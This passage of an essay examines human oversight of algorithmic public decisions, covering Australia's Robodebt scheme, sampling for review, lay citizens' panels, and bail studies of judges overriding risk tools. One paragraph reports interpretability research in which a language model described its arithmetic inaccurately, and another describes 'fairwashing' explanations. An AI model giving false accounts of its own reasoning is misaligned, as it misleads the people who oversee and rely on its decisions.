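3. Compare this average with what she reported earning in each fortnight when she was on benefits.
4. If the average is higher, invite her to prove that she didn't under-report.
5. If she doesn't prove it, demand repayment.

A student works for half the year, earns $13,000 and claims no benefits. She then studies for the other half, earns nothing and receives benefits. Averaging her income over the year gives $500 a fortnight. The software therefore counts $6,500 as undeclared income for the 13 fortnights when she was studying, and the department asks for some of her benefits back, even though she reported everything correctly.

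Averaging works for someone with a steady wage all year, but people on benefits are less likely than most to have one. An expert who reported to the later Royal Commission wrote on the tax policy blog Austaxpolicy that averaging is especially unreliable for students, because the tax year and the academic year don't coincide.

Officials had good reason to know this before they started. The Attorney-General's Department's *Summary of the Robodebt Royal Commission report* (2023) describes a 2014 analysis by the Department of Human Services, which ran the scheme, in which just over 95% of the debts calculated by averaging differed from the amounts calculated by hand. In the same year, lawyers at the Department of Social Services, which was responsible for the legislation, advised that debts calculated by averaging might not be consistent with it. The proposal that went to a Cabinet committee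 in March 2015 didn't mention averaging and stated that the way the government assessed income would not change.

Robodebt was not the kind of opaque system that Danaher worries about. Its rule, which divided a person's annual income by 26 to estimate their fortnightly income, was easy to follow, and many people worked out quite quickly what was wrong with it.

### Why hundreds of rulings didn't stop it

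Claimants could appeal to the Administrative Appeals Tribunal. On 8 March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor and tribunal member, ruled that averaged tax data couldn't prove that a debt existed, and directed the department to recalculate the claimant's debt from her fortnightly pay records. According to The Canberra Times, he ruled against the scheme four more times that year. The Australian judge Kyrou (2024) reports in *Mechanisms in the ART Bill to Thwart Robodebt-type Maladministration* that between 2016 and 2022 the tribunal made 431 decisions questioning the use of averaging, and about 114 accepting it in the circumstances of the case.

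The tribunal mostly got the answer right, but the scheme continued. Each ruling obliged the department to act only in that claimant's case. The tribunal heard first appeals in private, usually with only the claimant present, and didn't publish its decisions, so the next claimant couldn't know that others had won with the same argument. The department also didn't tell the tribunal about its earlier defeats, although Kyrou says its duties as a litigant required it to. The department treated disagreement among tribunal members as permission to continue.

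The department could have appealed, but a second appeal would usually have led to a published decision. An internal recommendation in May 2018 not to challenge one ruling included the warning that doing so would put averaging "squarely into the public arena". By not appealing, the department lost individual debts but avoided a public defeat that might have ended the scheme.

A more mundane part of the failure was that the department didn't read every ruling. The head of its appeals branch told the Royal Commission that she hadn't read Carney's. She said that her branch of 400 people couldn't read all 13,000 decisions the tribunal made each year (The New Daily, 2023). That is about 33 decisions per person. According to the same article, the government wrongly recovered more than $750 million from 381,000 people. There was roughly one critical ruling for every 880 of those people.

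The Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about federal agencies, could examine the whole scheme. In April 2017 the office concluded that the scheme was operating consistently with legal requirements. Social Services had first withheld the 2014 legal advice from the investigators, then supplied it while falsely claiming that the scheme had since changed. In 2026 the National Anti-Corruption Commission found that one senior official had corruptly misled the Ombudsman, and that another had misled colleagues who were preparing the Cabinet proposal. It found no corrupt conduct by the other four people it investigated.

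The Ombudsman had another chance in early 2019, when the office drafted a section questioning the scheme's legality. The head of Human Services objected, writing that the legal position was "not uncertain", and the Ombudsman removed the section. An investigator with the power to examine a rule can still fail if it relies on the agency for most of the facts and for assurance that the rule is lawful.

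In January 2017, after weeks of bad press, the department paused the online system while it made improvements. It added a manual step before the software could calculate a debt by averaging, but it kept the averaging. Bringing a person back into the process didn't help much because that person's job was to apply the same rule.

### How Robodebt ended

The scheme began to fail when claimants went to the Federal Court, where a judgment would have been public and hard to confine to one person. Madeleine Masterton filed a case in February 2019, and the department recalculated her debt five days later. Deanna Amato filed another in June. She had learned of her $2,754 debt only when the government took her $1,709 tax refund, because its letters had gone to an old address. InnovationAus reported that the government wiped the debt in September, as the court action approached. That corrected the decision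 about her, and she could have dropped the case, but the case went ahead.

By that time the litigation had forced the government to ask its lawyers about the rule. A private law firm had given Social Services a draft opinion in August 2018, but nobody there acted on it or had it finalised. In March 2019 government lawyers advised that Masterton had good prospects and suggested asking the Solicitor-General, one of the government's most senior legal advisers. His opinion that the averaging was unlawful arrived on 24 September, and the responsible minister learned of it on 29 October. On 19 November the minister announced that the government would no longer raise debts solely from averaged income. The government conceded that Amato's debt was unlawful, and on 27 November the court made orders in her case with the government's consent.

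No contested judgment struck down the rule. The government abandoned the rule when it could no longer expect to avoid such a judgment. It closed the scheme on 30 June 2020 and agreed to cancel the debts it had based on averaging. The Federal Court of Australia (2021) approved the settlement of a class action on 11 June 2021.

The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme (2023) delivered its report on 7 July 2023, more than six years after Carney's first ruling. It found that averaging, as the scheme used it, was neither accurate nor lawful. It heard evidence from the mothers of two young men who had been caught up in the scheme and died by suicide, and was confident that there were other such deaths. The government had budgeted for savings of $4.77 billion, but the Attorney-General's Department puts the estimated savings at $406 million and the costs at $971 million, a net loss of about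 $565 million. The commission concluded that individuals seeking review "could make no impression" on a failure of this kind.

That overstates the point a little, since people who won at the tribunal did get their own debts set aside, and the court cases that ended the scheme were also individual ones. But the tribunal had no way to move from correcting a decision to correcting the rule behind it. Australia has since tried to create one. Under the law that Kyrou describes, the tribunal's replacement must publish decisions that involve significant conclusions of law, and its president must tell ministers about systemic problems. A senior panel can also issue guidance that most other members must consider in similar cases. The law revives the Administrative Review Council, a watchdog that the government defunded in the same 2015–16 budget that launched Robodebt.

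Kyrou is confident that these measures together would have stopped the scheme, but he concedes that the department could have avoided a ruling from the senior panel by offering to settle. Publication therefore looks like the most useful of the changes, because once one decision is public, a department could keep avoiding such a ruling only by settling with everyone who reads it.

### Before or after deployment

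One response to Robodebt is that the government should have debated the scheme before it sent any letters. In a Boston Review article quoted on the blog downes.ca, the philosopher Annette Zimmermann and her co-authors argue that a democratic critique of algorithmic injustice needs deliberation both before and after deployment. They say society as a whole must first be able to ask whether to use AI in a particular field at all, because otherwise later accountability won't reflect the concerns of the people most affected.

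Santoro, who teaches management at Santa Clara University, is more pessimistic about what can be done afterwards. He calls it the "oversight fallacy" to attach accountability to visible outcomes after officials have delegated the real judgments to the system's design. He imagines a city that hands traffic, energy, policing and budgeting to one platform. Investment gradually shifts towards neighbourhoods that already do well. Police go where the records show the most incidents, and they record more incidents there because they are present. No single decision is clearly wrong, so a resident who appealed against one would probably lose.

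Santoro therefore wants governments to set "guardrails" in advance, specifying what a system may optimise, which data it may use, when it may act alone, and what should trigger a review or a shutdown. Lyons and colleagues describe a related proposal, "contestability by design", in which a representative sample of the people affected would help design a system, partly so that fewer people would need to contest its decisions later.

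The two positions are closer than they look, because a guardrail that triggers a review has to operate after deployment, and somebody has to do the review. Santoro's objection is strongest against reviewers who see only outputs. A panel that could reopen the platform's objectives wouldn't be limited to the last step, though it might still start work after the city had spent the money.

Robodebt partly supports each side. Officials examined the proposal beforehand, and the lawyers among them reached the right answer. Their advice made no difference because those who knew about the problem worked in two departments under pressure to find savings, and the Cabinet paper didn't mention it. The Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended consulting advocacy groups before any similar change to social security. Those groups would have been harder to keep quiet. In 2017, the Australian Council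 of Social Service objected to the averaging itself and to making claimants disprove their debts. The minister dealt with some of its practical complaints but changed neither feature.

He also believed that Cabinet's decision bound him to keep them. By then the government was counting on savings from welfare compliance to help balance its budget. This is a good reason to deliberate early, because a rule is harder to change once ministers have spent the savings and defended the scheme on television.

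But some faults only appear in use. In the 2015 pilot, about 60% of the people whom the department tried to contact didn't respond, far more than the budget had assumed. This mattered because the scheme treated silence as a failure to disprove the debt. Officials drafted a brief on the results for the head of the department but decided not to send it. The best time for a reviewing body to meet is probably after a pilot like this one, when it has results to examine, and before anyone has put the savings in a budget. It would need to meet again once the system was running, because rules, data and claimants all change.

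### Sampling a million decisions

A panel that reviews a running system has too many decisions to deliberate on each one. Spending 20 minutes on each of a million decisions would take about 185 years of full-time work. The panel can review a random sample instead.

Suppose 1% of the decisions are wrong. The chance that one randomly chosen decision is sound is 0.99, and the chance that *n* of them are all sound is 0.99ⁿ. For 299 decisions this is just under 5%, so a sample of 299 has a 95% chance of including at least one error. If the panel spent 20 minutes on each decision, it would need about 100 hours. The required sample is almost the same size whether the agency made a hundred thousand decisions or a hundred million.

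A sample can include an error that reviewers don't notice. If they recognise only half of the errors they see, the chance that a random case leads them to spot one falls from 1% to 0.5%, and they need 598 cases for the same 95% chance. This assumes that they have an even chance of recognising each error, independently of the others. If they always notice a misspelt name but never question an averaged income, reading more files won't reveal the problem with averaging. Amato's file might have looked orderly, with letters sent and no reply received.

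A very small sample can be enough to detect a common fault. The department found that just over 95% of Robodebt's averaged debts differed from the manual calculation, so properly recalculating a single file would have had a 95% chance of showing a discrepancy. The lack of a sample therefore doesn't explain why the scheme continued.

Many decisions can be wrong even if a sample contains no errors. If reviewers would recognise every error and find none in 299 cases, they can be fairly confident that the error rate is below 1%, but nearly 10,000 in a million decisions could still be wrong. A $20 mistake and a wrongful eviction also count equally in the sample unless the panel weights them differently.

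Random samples are most likely to miss rare harms to small groups. Suppose 1,000 of the million decisions concern people recently released from prison, a group whose vulnerability the Robodebt department chose to disregard in its compliance reviews. If the system gets half of these decisions wrong, it makes 500 serious errors, or 0.05% of all decisions. A random sample of 299 decisions has about a 14% chance of including even one of these errors.

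The remedy is to sample former prisoners separately. Five of their files, chosen at random, would have a 97% chance of including an error. But the panel has to know to look there, and it won't learn that from a general random sample. Complaints, appeals and advocacy groups are often a good guide to where to look, though they don't reliably show how common a fault is, since many people never appeal and some, like Amato, don't know for months that they have anything to appeal. An agency could also use AI to choose the cases, but that might make the panel less independent.

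Sampling can also fail to reveal that a rule has the wrong aim. Reviewers could check 299 bail files against the 20% threshold and find that the court had applied it correctly every time. Unless they also saw the totals, they would not learn that the threshold needlessly flags 280 in every thousand defendants.

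## Whether lay people can understand enough to judge

A panel can meet at the right time, with the right files in front of it, and still fail because nobody on it understands them. Danaher gives two reasons to doubt that human review can make up for the opacity of algorithms. Spelled out, his argument runs:

1. Reviewers can correct a decision only if they understand the grounds for it.
2. The grounds of some algorithmic decisions are beyond anyone's understanding, so nobody can correct those decisions.
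3. Experts can understand the grounds of the rest, but citizens and courts can't, so they must rely on what experts tell them.
4. They are unlikely to have the confidence to challenge those experts.
5. Therefore, human review either fails or replaces rule by algorithm with rule by experts.

Danaher doesn't state the first premise, but the second needs it.

To test the argument, suppose a benefits office uses software to score claimants for fraud risk and investigates those with high scores. The score is based on a claimant's year of birth and 30 other details. A woman born in 1998 gets a high score, and a panel of residents wants to know whether the office is treating people like her properly.

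### How the score works and what is wrong with it

The panel could ask how the score combines year of birth with its other inputs, what the office wanted the score to predict, which records the contractor built it from, and how often it is wrong about different groups. Danaher's doubts are mostly about the first question, how the score works, but many faults involve the other three.

Suppose 2% of claimants commit fraud, whatever their age. In past years the office investigated half of its 10,000 claimants under 30 and a tenth of its 40,000 older ones, choosing at random within each group. It found 100 frauds among the younger claimants and 80 among the older ones. If the contractor counts everyone the office never investigated as honest, the fraud rate in the records is 1% for younger claimants and 0.2% for older ones, a fivefold difference that arises because the office investigated younger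 claimants at five times the rate.

A score built on these records would add points for being young, even if it were fully transparent. Someone reading the code would learn how many points a birth year of 1998 adds, but not that the difference came from the investigators' habits. The panel could discover this by asking how many people in each group the office had investigated. It would find 100 frauds in 5,000 investigations in one group and 80 in 4,000 in the other, a rate of 2% in both.

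What the panel needs to know depends on the fault. If the woman's file wrongly gives her year of birth as 1989, she only needs to see the file to spot the error. To judge whether the office should treat people differently by age, the panel needs to know that the score uses year of birth, what the office gains from this, and how many honest people of each age it flags. How the software works matters when the mistake is in the software. If the database stores years as two digits, for example, the software may read 04 as 1904 and treat a young man as if he were over 100. A programmer has to fix that, but any caseworker who saw his age on the screen would know that something was wrong.

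So the first premise is too strong if "grounds" means the computation. It is more plausible if "grounds" means the reasons that would justify the decision, and the office can give those even when nobody can follow the computation. The office can also rescore a copy of the woman's file with only her year of birth changed. If making her 30 years older sharply lowers her score, the panel learns that her age mattered, and nobody has to interpret the software.

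This doesn't fully answer Danaher's doubt. Error rates describe thousands of people, but the woman wants to know about herself. If changing each of her details separately makes little difference to her score, the score comes from some combination of them, and perhaps nobody can tell her which. The second premise may be true in her case.

### Relying on experts without obeying them

Danaher points out that when machine learning researchers call a system interpretable, they often mean that suitably trained colleagues can interpret it, which isn't enough for political purposes. This seems right, and it means that a panel of residents will need experts for some questions. But the panel can rely on an expert's answer without letting her make the decision. If a statistician tells the panel that dropping year of birth would let 40 more frauds a year go undetected, the panel can still decide whether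 treating all ages alike is worth that.

The danger is greater when the panel's only expert works for the contractor. The panel then can't tell whether 40 is a fair estimate, and may not know what else to ask. It would do better with enough time to question two experts who have different interests.

There is a little evidence that lay people can gain the confidence to question experts about AI. Manchester Metropolitan University trained residents for a People's Panel for AI, which questioned businesses about their products. Members reported feeling more able to question businesses and researchers, and the university says the panel led to changes in product design and ethical practice. This is the organisers' own account, and confident questions aren't always good ones, but it is some evidence against Danaher's fourth premise.

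Lay people may want algorithms to be open to checking without wanting to do all the checking themselves. In BritainThinks' *Complete transparency, complete simplicity*, a British study of algorithms in the public sector, participants had little personal interest in the details but thought that both citizens and experts should have access to them. A citizens' jury organised by the RSA, a British charity, wanted an external body to audit AI used in recruitment.

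### Bringing in what the industry knows

The people who know most about the score probably work for the company that built it. Buhmann and Fieseler, in *Deep Learning Meets Deep Democracy*, propose a way to bring such knowledge into public deliberation. They distinguish three sources of opacity:

- **Strategic opacity** is deliberate. The office might refuse to say that it uses year of birth because claimants could game the score, which would be a poor excuse here, since they can't change when they were born.
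- **Expert opacity** arises when specialists understand a system and lay people don't.
- **True opacity** defeats the developers as well. They may be unable to say why a combination of details produces a high score, or what the score will do to people's behaviour over several years.

Disclosure rules can reduce strategic opacity, and good teaching can reduce expert opacity. But Buhmann and Fieseler argue that people can understand a truly opaque system only gradually, by observing it in use, and the company sees only part of that use. Claimants see other parts, so they know things about the score that its developers don't.

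They therefore divide the work. Committees of experts, with industry taking an active part, assess the system and suggest ways to govern it. The wider public debates whether the system's effects are acceptable and raises problems the experts missed. Mini-publics translate technical findings for the public and public concerns for the experts. Industry should stay out of the mini-publics as far as possible.

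In the benefits case, experts might report how many honest people the score flags in each age group. A mini-public would put the report into plain language, and claimants, unions and journalists would argue about whether age should count. If claimants then reported that the office kept investigating people who had just left care, the experts could study that next.

On this model, citizens need some reason to trust the committee, but they needn't be able to examine the score or follow every step of the experts' reasoning. Buhmann and Fieseler borrow an idea from the political theorist Alfred Moore, in which the committee's losing minority confirms that the majority took its objections seriously and that the minority had a fair chance to block the decision. Outsiders would then learn something useful about how the committee argued, though they would learn less if every member had a similar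 background and nobody had thought to object.

Buhmann and Fieseler concede that companies have reasons to protect their information advantage, and that a company may find dialogue easier than changing what it does. But they argue that apparent "ethics washing" may be an early stage of real reform, and that companies with systems they can't fully explain will come to see open discussion as the best way to manage the risk. This is rather hopeful, because a company may well want help understanding its own systems but has less reason to reveal information it profits from keeping secret. A contract that requires the company to answer the panel's questions looks more dependable than its goodwill.

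They also acknowledge Lafont's worry that mini-publics could displace the public, and call for research on whether this happens. Their own examples add to the worry, because they describe a mini-public as a sample of citizens but also allow it to be a think tank or an interest group. They suggest that groups convened by the Institute of Electrical and Electronics Engineers could serve as mini-publics. A group of engineers may be excellent at explaining a fraud score, but it is not a sample of the people who receive such scores.

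Another difficulty is that they leave "narrow" technical questions to expert committees, and they count trade-offs between reliability and cost among these. In the benefits case, this could include the threshold for investigating someone, which the committee might settle before the mini-public met.

### What lay panels made of the trade-off

The most detailed evidence comes from two British citizens' juries held in February 2019, which van der Veer, Riste and colleagues (2021) describe in *Trading off accuracy and explainability in AI decision-making*. The juries met in Manchester and Coventry, each with 18 people whose backgrounds roughly matched England's population. They heard from experts, including one who argued for accuracy and one who argued for explanations. On the third and fourth of their five days, they considered four imaginary uses of AI.

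For each use, they chose between three systems. According to the ICO's *Project explAIn* (2019), a report by the British data protection regulator, which helped commission the juries, system A was 75% accurate and fully explained, B was 85% accurate and partly explained, and C was 95% accurate with no explanation. "Fully" meant that one could trace the system's reasoning from start to end. "Partly" meant that one knew which factors were important but not how they mattered. The 36 jurors voted as follows:

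| Use of AI | A: full explanation | B: partial explanation | C: no explanation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Diagnosing strokes | 0 | 5 | 31 |
| Matching kidneys to patients | 1 | 2 | 33 |
| Shortlisting job applicants | 7 | 20 | 9 |
| Choosing offenders for rehabilitation instead of prosecution | 15 | 13 | 8 |

These answers look considered. In the medical cases, jurors wanted a quick and correct result, and one compared a kidney match to winning the lottery, where nobody needs to know the order the balls came up. They cared less about accuracy in recruitment because they doubted there was a single best person for a job. In the criminal case, they worried about biased data and wanted offenders to know what to work on. ICO adds that no juror wanted explanations in every context.

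The jurors valued explanations partly because people could use them to improve their prospects. In medicine, some thought explanations less useful because patients couldn't change the relevant factors. They might think the same about the benefits score, since a claimant can't change her year of birth. But jurors also wanted explanations so that people could challenge a decision or check it for bias, and for those purposes a claimant may most need to know about a factor she can't change.

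The votes also show how much accuracy people may give up to get an explanation. In 1,000 decisions, system A makes 250 errors and C makes 50. If nobody corrects C's errors, A matches C's accuracy only when people use A's explanations to correct 200 errors without overturning any correct decisions. The 15 jurors who chose A for offenders either expected appeals to correct many errors or valued explanations for other reasons.

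The result may depend on which jurors and witnesses take part. Both juries had the same materials and facilitators, but votes on recruitment split evenly between the three systems in Manchester, while 14 of the 18 jurors in Coventry chose system B. Witnesses for the medical cases included a patient waiting for a kidney, but for recruitment and criminal justice, jurors heard from people who would use the system and not from anyone it might reject.

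Before the juries, 23 of the 36 jurors said they weren't comfortable with fully automating more decisions as systems became more accurate. Large majorities later chose the unexplained system for medicine, but that was a different question, so comparing the answers doesn't show how much the jurors' views changed.

*Knowledge and support for AI in the public sector* (Arnesen, Broderstad and colleagues, 2024) reports a Norwegian experiment in which people deliberated on the use of AI in resettling refugees, moving people from welfare into work, and granting parole. The researchers surveyed participants before and after, and compared them with a control group. Participants became more supportive of AI as they learned about these uses. This shows that learning can change people's minds, but a sales pitch can too, so greater support isn't evidence of better judgment.

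A more serious limit of the British juries is that jurors didn't have to find faults in the systems. The organisers told them that system C was 95% accurate, and they could take that as given. Real reviewers have to ask whether the figure is true, and an explanation could help them find out. ICO acknowledges that the emphasis on accuracy may have led jurors to trust the systems too much. It also notes that some experts reject the trade-off between accuracy and explainability, because there are ways to explain highly accurate systems. Van der Veer's team accepts that simple models are sometimes as accurate as complex ones. A panel reviewing the benefits score should therefore ask whether the contractor tried a simpler model.

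More recent panels have had other problems. *Deliberating the algorithmic future* (Pop Stefanija and Heyman, 2026) describes a citizens' jury in Brussels on an AI system that would ration electricity during shortages. The jurors kept asking what data the system would use and how it would decide. These were the right questions, but the system was only an idea, so the researchers had no definite answers. The organisers had also told the facilitators to discourage jurors from asking whether to use AI at all, and one juror complained about this afterwards. The jury produced a list of principles such as fairness and privacy, which Pop Stefanija and Heyman admit looked much like experts' lists.

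In Brussels, the jurors' stamina may have been a problem, but their ability doesn't seem to have been. Each of the three sessions lasted eight hours, and attendance fell from 14 to 12 to 9, out of 20 people selected. Other recent panels have dealt with AI in general. *Citizens' Assembly on artificial intelligence* (EPFL AI Center, 2026) describes one in French-speaking Switzerland that had 40 members and produced 20 proposals. It would be more informative to give a panel a working fraud score with a known fault, such as the skewed records, and see whether the members find the fault.

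### Whether to believe the explanation

Suppose the office tells the woman that her score was high because she had moved three times and her income varied. If the score comes from a simple points table, she can check this explanation by adding up the points. If the scoring method is more complex, the explanation probably comes from a second piece of software and may be false.

Buhmann and Fieseler warn that attempts to explain AI can obscure it further, and cite research on "fairwashing", or making an unfair system look fair. For example, a contractor could build a simple model that imitates the score without using year of birth. Young people tend to move often and have irregular incomes, so a model using those factors instead might agree with the real score in 95 cases out of 100. The contractor could then present this model as the explanation, and every factor in it would look acceptable,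 even though the office hadn't used it to score anyone.

A language model can give a fluent, sensible explanation of its own answer that is wrong, and so mislead people without anyone intending it. In *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (2025), Jack Lindsey and colleagues at the AI company Anthropic traced how one of its models added 36 and 59. One pathway estimated the rough size of the sum while another worked out the last digit. When they asked the model how it had got the answer, it instead described carrying the one, as taught in school. Their method for looking inside the model gave them a satisfying picture for only about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and both models and methods have since moved on.

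The same is true of people. At discussions the ICO held with people who build, buy or advise on AI systems, some participants argued that humans often explain their decisions in ways that make themselves look good. But software is easier to check than an official, because the panel can have it decide the same case again. If the explanation doesn't mention age, and changing the year of birth on a copy of the woman's file changes her score, the explanation has left out something that mattered. If the score stays the same, the explanation has passed one test, though year of birth may still matter for other people, or in combination with details the panel didn't change.

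The panel would therefore do best to treat an explanation as a claim that the office has to defend. Another AI system could help check it, but the panel would then depend on whoever built that system. Even an accurate explanation wouldn't show that the decision was justified. For example, "Your score was high because you are young" could accurately explain the skewed benefits score without justifying it.

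### Which faults lay people can find

Lay people can find many problems without technical help if the office shows them the documents. A claimant can spot a wrong entry in her own file. A panel can object to the use of age, or to an office that looked for fraud but not for people it was underpaying. Residents may also know things that aren't in any document. Some refugees arrive without papers, and an official estimates their year of birth. A panel member from a refugee family might realise that the score is calculated as if these estimates were exact, which a statistician who sees only the recorded dates might never suspect.

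Lay people need experts to find faults that show up only in large numbers of cases or in the code. Suppose the panel persuades the office to stop using year of birth. The other 30 details may still reveal roughly how old people are, so younger claimants may go on getting higher scores. Someone has to compare the scores by age and work out whether any remaining difference reflects real fraud or past habits in choosing whom to investigate. A panel could request this test and understand the result, but most panels couldn't carry it out, and some wouldn't think of it.

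Some faults may escape everyone. If each of the 30 other details had only two possible values, they could combine in more than a billion ways for every year of birth, and the office has only 50,000 claimants. Engineers can run millions of invented cases through the software, but they also need a way to recognise a wrong score. A fault in how the software scores one rare combination could go unnoticed until it affects a real person, and perhaps afterwards. Slow effects are also hard to trace. If investigations of their friends lead young people to stop claiming money they are owed, there is no file to review.

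The panel can decide how much risk of such faults to accept, even though it can't find them by trying harder. It might allow the complex score for choosing which files a caseworker reads first, but require a simple points table before the office stops anyone's payments, even if the table catches fewer frauds. The British jurors made a similar choice when they accepted an unexplained system for kidney transplants and mostly refused one for offenders.

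## Whether human correction makes decisions better

People who understand a system can still make its decisions worse, because they will reverse some that were right. Three rates determine whether their corrections do more good than harm:

- *e* is the share of the AI's decisions that are wrong.
- *d* is the share of those wrong decisions that reviewers overturn.
- *f* is the share of right decisions that reviewers overturn by mistake.

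Suppose each decision is a yes or a no, so that overturning a wrong one makes it right. Reviewers leave old errors in a share *e*(1 − *d*) of all decisions and introduce new ones in a share (1 − *e*)*f*. The error rate after review is therefore

*e*(1 − *d*) + (1 − *e*)*f*

Suppose an AI system gets a share *e* of decisions wrong, and human reviewers correct a share *d* of those errors but wrongly change a share *f* of the correct decisions. Review lowers the error rate only if reviewers remove more errors than they introduce, so *ed* must be greater than (1 − *e*)*f*, or equivalently, *d*/*f* must be greater than (1 − *e*)/*e*.

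Suppose reviewers catch half of the wrong decisions and spoil one right decision in twenty.

| AI's error rate | Errors removed per 1,000 decisions | Errors introduced per 1,000 decisions | Error rate after review |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20% | 100 | 40 | 14% |
| 10% | 50 | 45 | 9.5% |
| 2% | 10 | 49 | 5.9% |

The same reviewers, working equally well, reduce the errors of a poor system but nearly triple those of a good one. Their review makes no net difference to the number of errors when the AI gets about one decision in eleven wrong. To improve on an AI with a 2% error rate while still catching half its errors, they would have to wrongly overturn fewer than one in 98 of its correct decisions. An agency that upgrades its software should therefore check whether its old review process still helps.

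Overreliance, the acceptance of wrong AI advice, is 1 − *d* in this notation. If an agency tries to reduce it by telling staff to override more often, *f* will rise along with *d* unless staff also get better at telling good advice from bad. Reviewers who reverse decisions at random have equal *d* and *f*, and they make decisions worse overall whenever the AI is right more than half the time.

### Reviewing appeals instead of everything

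Reviewers do much better if they see only the cases most likely to be wrong. If the AI with the 2% error rate makes 10,000 decisions, 200 will be wrong. If 500 people appeal and 100 of them have good grounds, the error rate among the appeals is 20%. The same reviewers would correct 50 of these errors and spoil 20 right decisions, leaving 170 errors in all, compared with 590 if they reviewed all 10,000 decisions.

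Appeals may also raise *d*, because the reviewer hears from someone who knows the facts. But appeals don't correct the other 100 errors, and they tend to correct only mistakes that hurt the claimant, because someone who wrongly keeps a benefit has no reason to appeal.

An agency can also flag cases for review itself, for example those where the software's score falls near the threshold. This works if errors cluster there. It would have missed most of Robodebt's false debts, because the software applied the same bad rule every time.

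The formula covers only factual errors and counts them all equally. A panel that reverses detentions because it considers the court's threshold too low is making a value choice, but the formula would count many of those reversals as spoiled decisions. The formula also assumes that someone eventually finds out which decisions were right, which is difficult in the criminal courts, where most of the field evidence comes from.

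### What happened when judges saw a risk score

A judge who jails a defendant before trial never learns what he would have done if released. Researchers who look only at released defendants can therefore see when the judge was too lenient but not when she was too harsh.

*Does AI help humans make better decisions?* (Ben-Michael, Greiner and colleagues, 2025) analysed 1,891 first-arrest cases from a randomised trial in Dane County, Wisconsin. In each case, a judge chose between requiring cash bail and releasing the person without a deposit. In a random half of the cases, the judge also received the output of the Public Safety Assessment, a tool that uses age and criminal history to predict missed court dates and new crimes, and recommends one of the two options.

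Randomisation lets the researchers tell whether the tool's advice reduces needless bail without knowing which bail decisions were needless. For example, if each half has 1,000 arrested people, 750 of them might commit no new crime if released without bail. Nobody knows who the 750 are, but chance makes their number about the same in both halves. If judges release 600 of them without bail when they see the advice and 580 when they don't, they must have required bail needlessly from 150 people in one half and 170 in the other.

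In the trial of the tool, judges departed from its recommendation in roughly 30% of cases. Seeing the recommendation raised their agreement with it by about 5.6 percentage points but made no significant difference to their error rate, either overall or among male, female, white or non-white defendants.

This null result concerns what a tool adds to a judge's decisions. The value of human correction depends instead on what a judge adds to the tool, and here the trial's results are more favorable to the judges. Ben-Michael and colleagues estimate that the tool alone would have required cash bail needlessly more often than the judges did, whether or not the judges had seen its advice, without clearly catching more people who went on to commit crimes. Judges working alone did better than the tool if one needless cash bail is at least 1.78 times as bad as one release that leads to a new crime.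 Below that ratio, the data don't show which did better. Llama 3, an open language model long since overtaken by newer ones, was also harsher than the judges when the researchers gave it the same information.

These are interim results from one county, covering about 40% of the cases in the trial. They also depend on the tool's threshold for recommending bail rather than release. If that threshold is too low, the county could raise it, and the judges' advantage might shrink.

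### Which judges gain from overriding

*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) measures judges' skill separately from their leniency by comparing each judge with an algorithm that releases the same share of defendants. If a judge releases 70% of defendants, for example, the algorithm releases the 70% it rates as lowest risk. A judge who overrides the algorithm only because she is more lenient would then do as well as it does. She does better or worse only if she is better or worse at predicting who will miss court or be arrested again.

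The study covers a large city in the mid-Atlantic region of the United States, where cases reach judges more or less at random and judges often override the algorithm's recommendations. On average, their overrides raised pretrial misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, an increase of about 15%. Ninety percent of the judges did worse than the algorithm when they overrode it. Nearly 70% did no better than they would have by overriding at random, which means their *d* in the formula was no higher than their *f*.

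The other 10% of judges beat the algorithm, but the sample had only 62 judges, so this group is about six people. They resembled their colleagues in age, politics and experience, and they overrode the algorithm about as often and for similar-looking defendants. But they were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement.

The difference seems to lie in how judges used information the algorithm didn't have. In a survey, the better judges said they gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the weaker judges said they gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses, which predict little. After hearing the case of someone arrested for a serious violent crime while on release, they became more likely to jail the low-risk defendants who came next, even though those defendants had no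 connection to the case.

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi describe this as the basic trade-off in letting people correct software. Judges can notice relevant facts that nobody has entered in a database, but they also respond to irrelevant ones, such as a defendant's demeanour or their own tiredness. Some also make poor use of the information in the file. In another bail study covered by the review, judges released defendants with a predicted risk of 75% nearly as often as those with a risk of 48%.

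Public scrutiny alone may not make judges better at correcting algorithmic recommendations. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) examines bail judges facing competitive elections. Just before the vote, these judges became much more likely to follow recommendations to detain high-risk defendants. Afterwards they returned to their usual behavior, and misconduct rates changed little throughout. The judges apparently did what was safest for themselves. Having to give reasons to colleagues is a different kind of pressure from an election, and this study does not show whether it works better.

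Overrides can also affect groups differently. Megan Stevenson and Jennifer Doleac studied a tool that Virginia introduced to identify low-risk offenders whom judges could keep out of prison. According to Dyevre and Shahvaroughi, they found that judges often departed from the tool's advice, and that defendants' age, marital status, employment and race all predicted these departures. Black defendants received longer sentences relative to the advice. This may reflect bias, although judges might also have been responding to something correlated with race that the researchers couldn't see. Stevenson and Doleac's simulation suggests that always following the tool would have shortened sentences and sent fewer people to prison, but slightly increased reoffending. Virginia's legislature wanted fewer low-risk people in prison, so the judges' corrections made the results worse by that standard.

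The Dane County judges look better than their tool, while most judges in the mid-Atlantic city look worse than theirs. The studies differ not only in their tools and places but also in how they compared judges with the tools. The Wisconsin researchers evaluated their tool at the threshold the county used, whereas Angelova and colleagues in effect moved the algorithm's threshold to match each judge. A judge can help correct for a tool's badly chosen threshold and still be poor at identifying the individual cases the tool gets wrong. In that case, having someone reconsider the threshold would be better than relying on a judge to override the tool case by case.

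### Whether people trust software too much

Dyevre and Shahvaroughi find little sign that judges simply follow the computer's advice, as critics of automation often predict officials will. Three of the studies they reviewed report frequent overrides, and Stevenson and Doleac found that the influence of Virginia's risk tool faded over time. In a laboratory experiment, people who saw an algorithm's advice changed their predictions in only 7% of cases. Dyevre and Shahvaroughi conclude that risk tools have so far had modest effects at most, partly because judges ignore them so often.

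A judge can override an AI often and still rely on it too much. Suppose the AI is wrong in 10% of cases and the judge reverses 30% of its decisions at random. She still accepts 70% of its errors, and her reversals raise the error rate from 10% to 34%.

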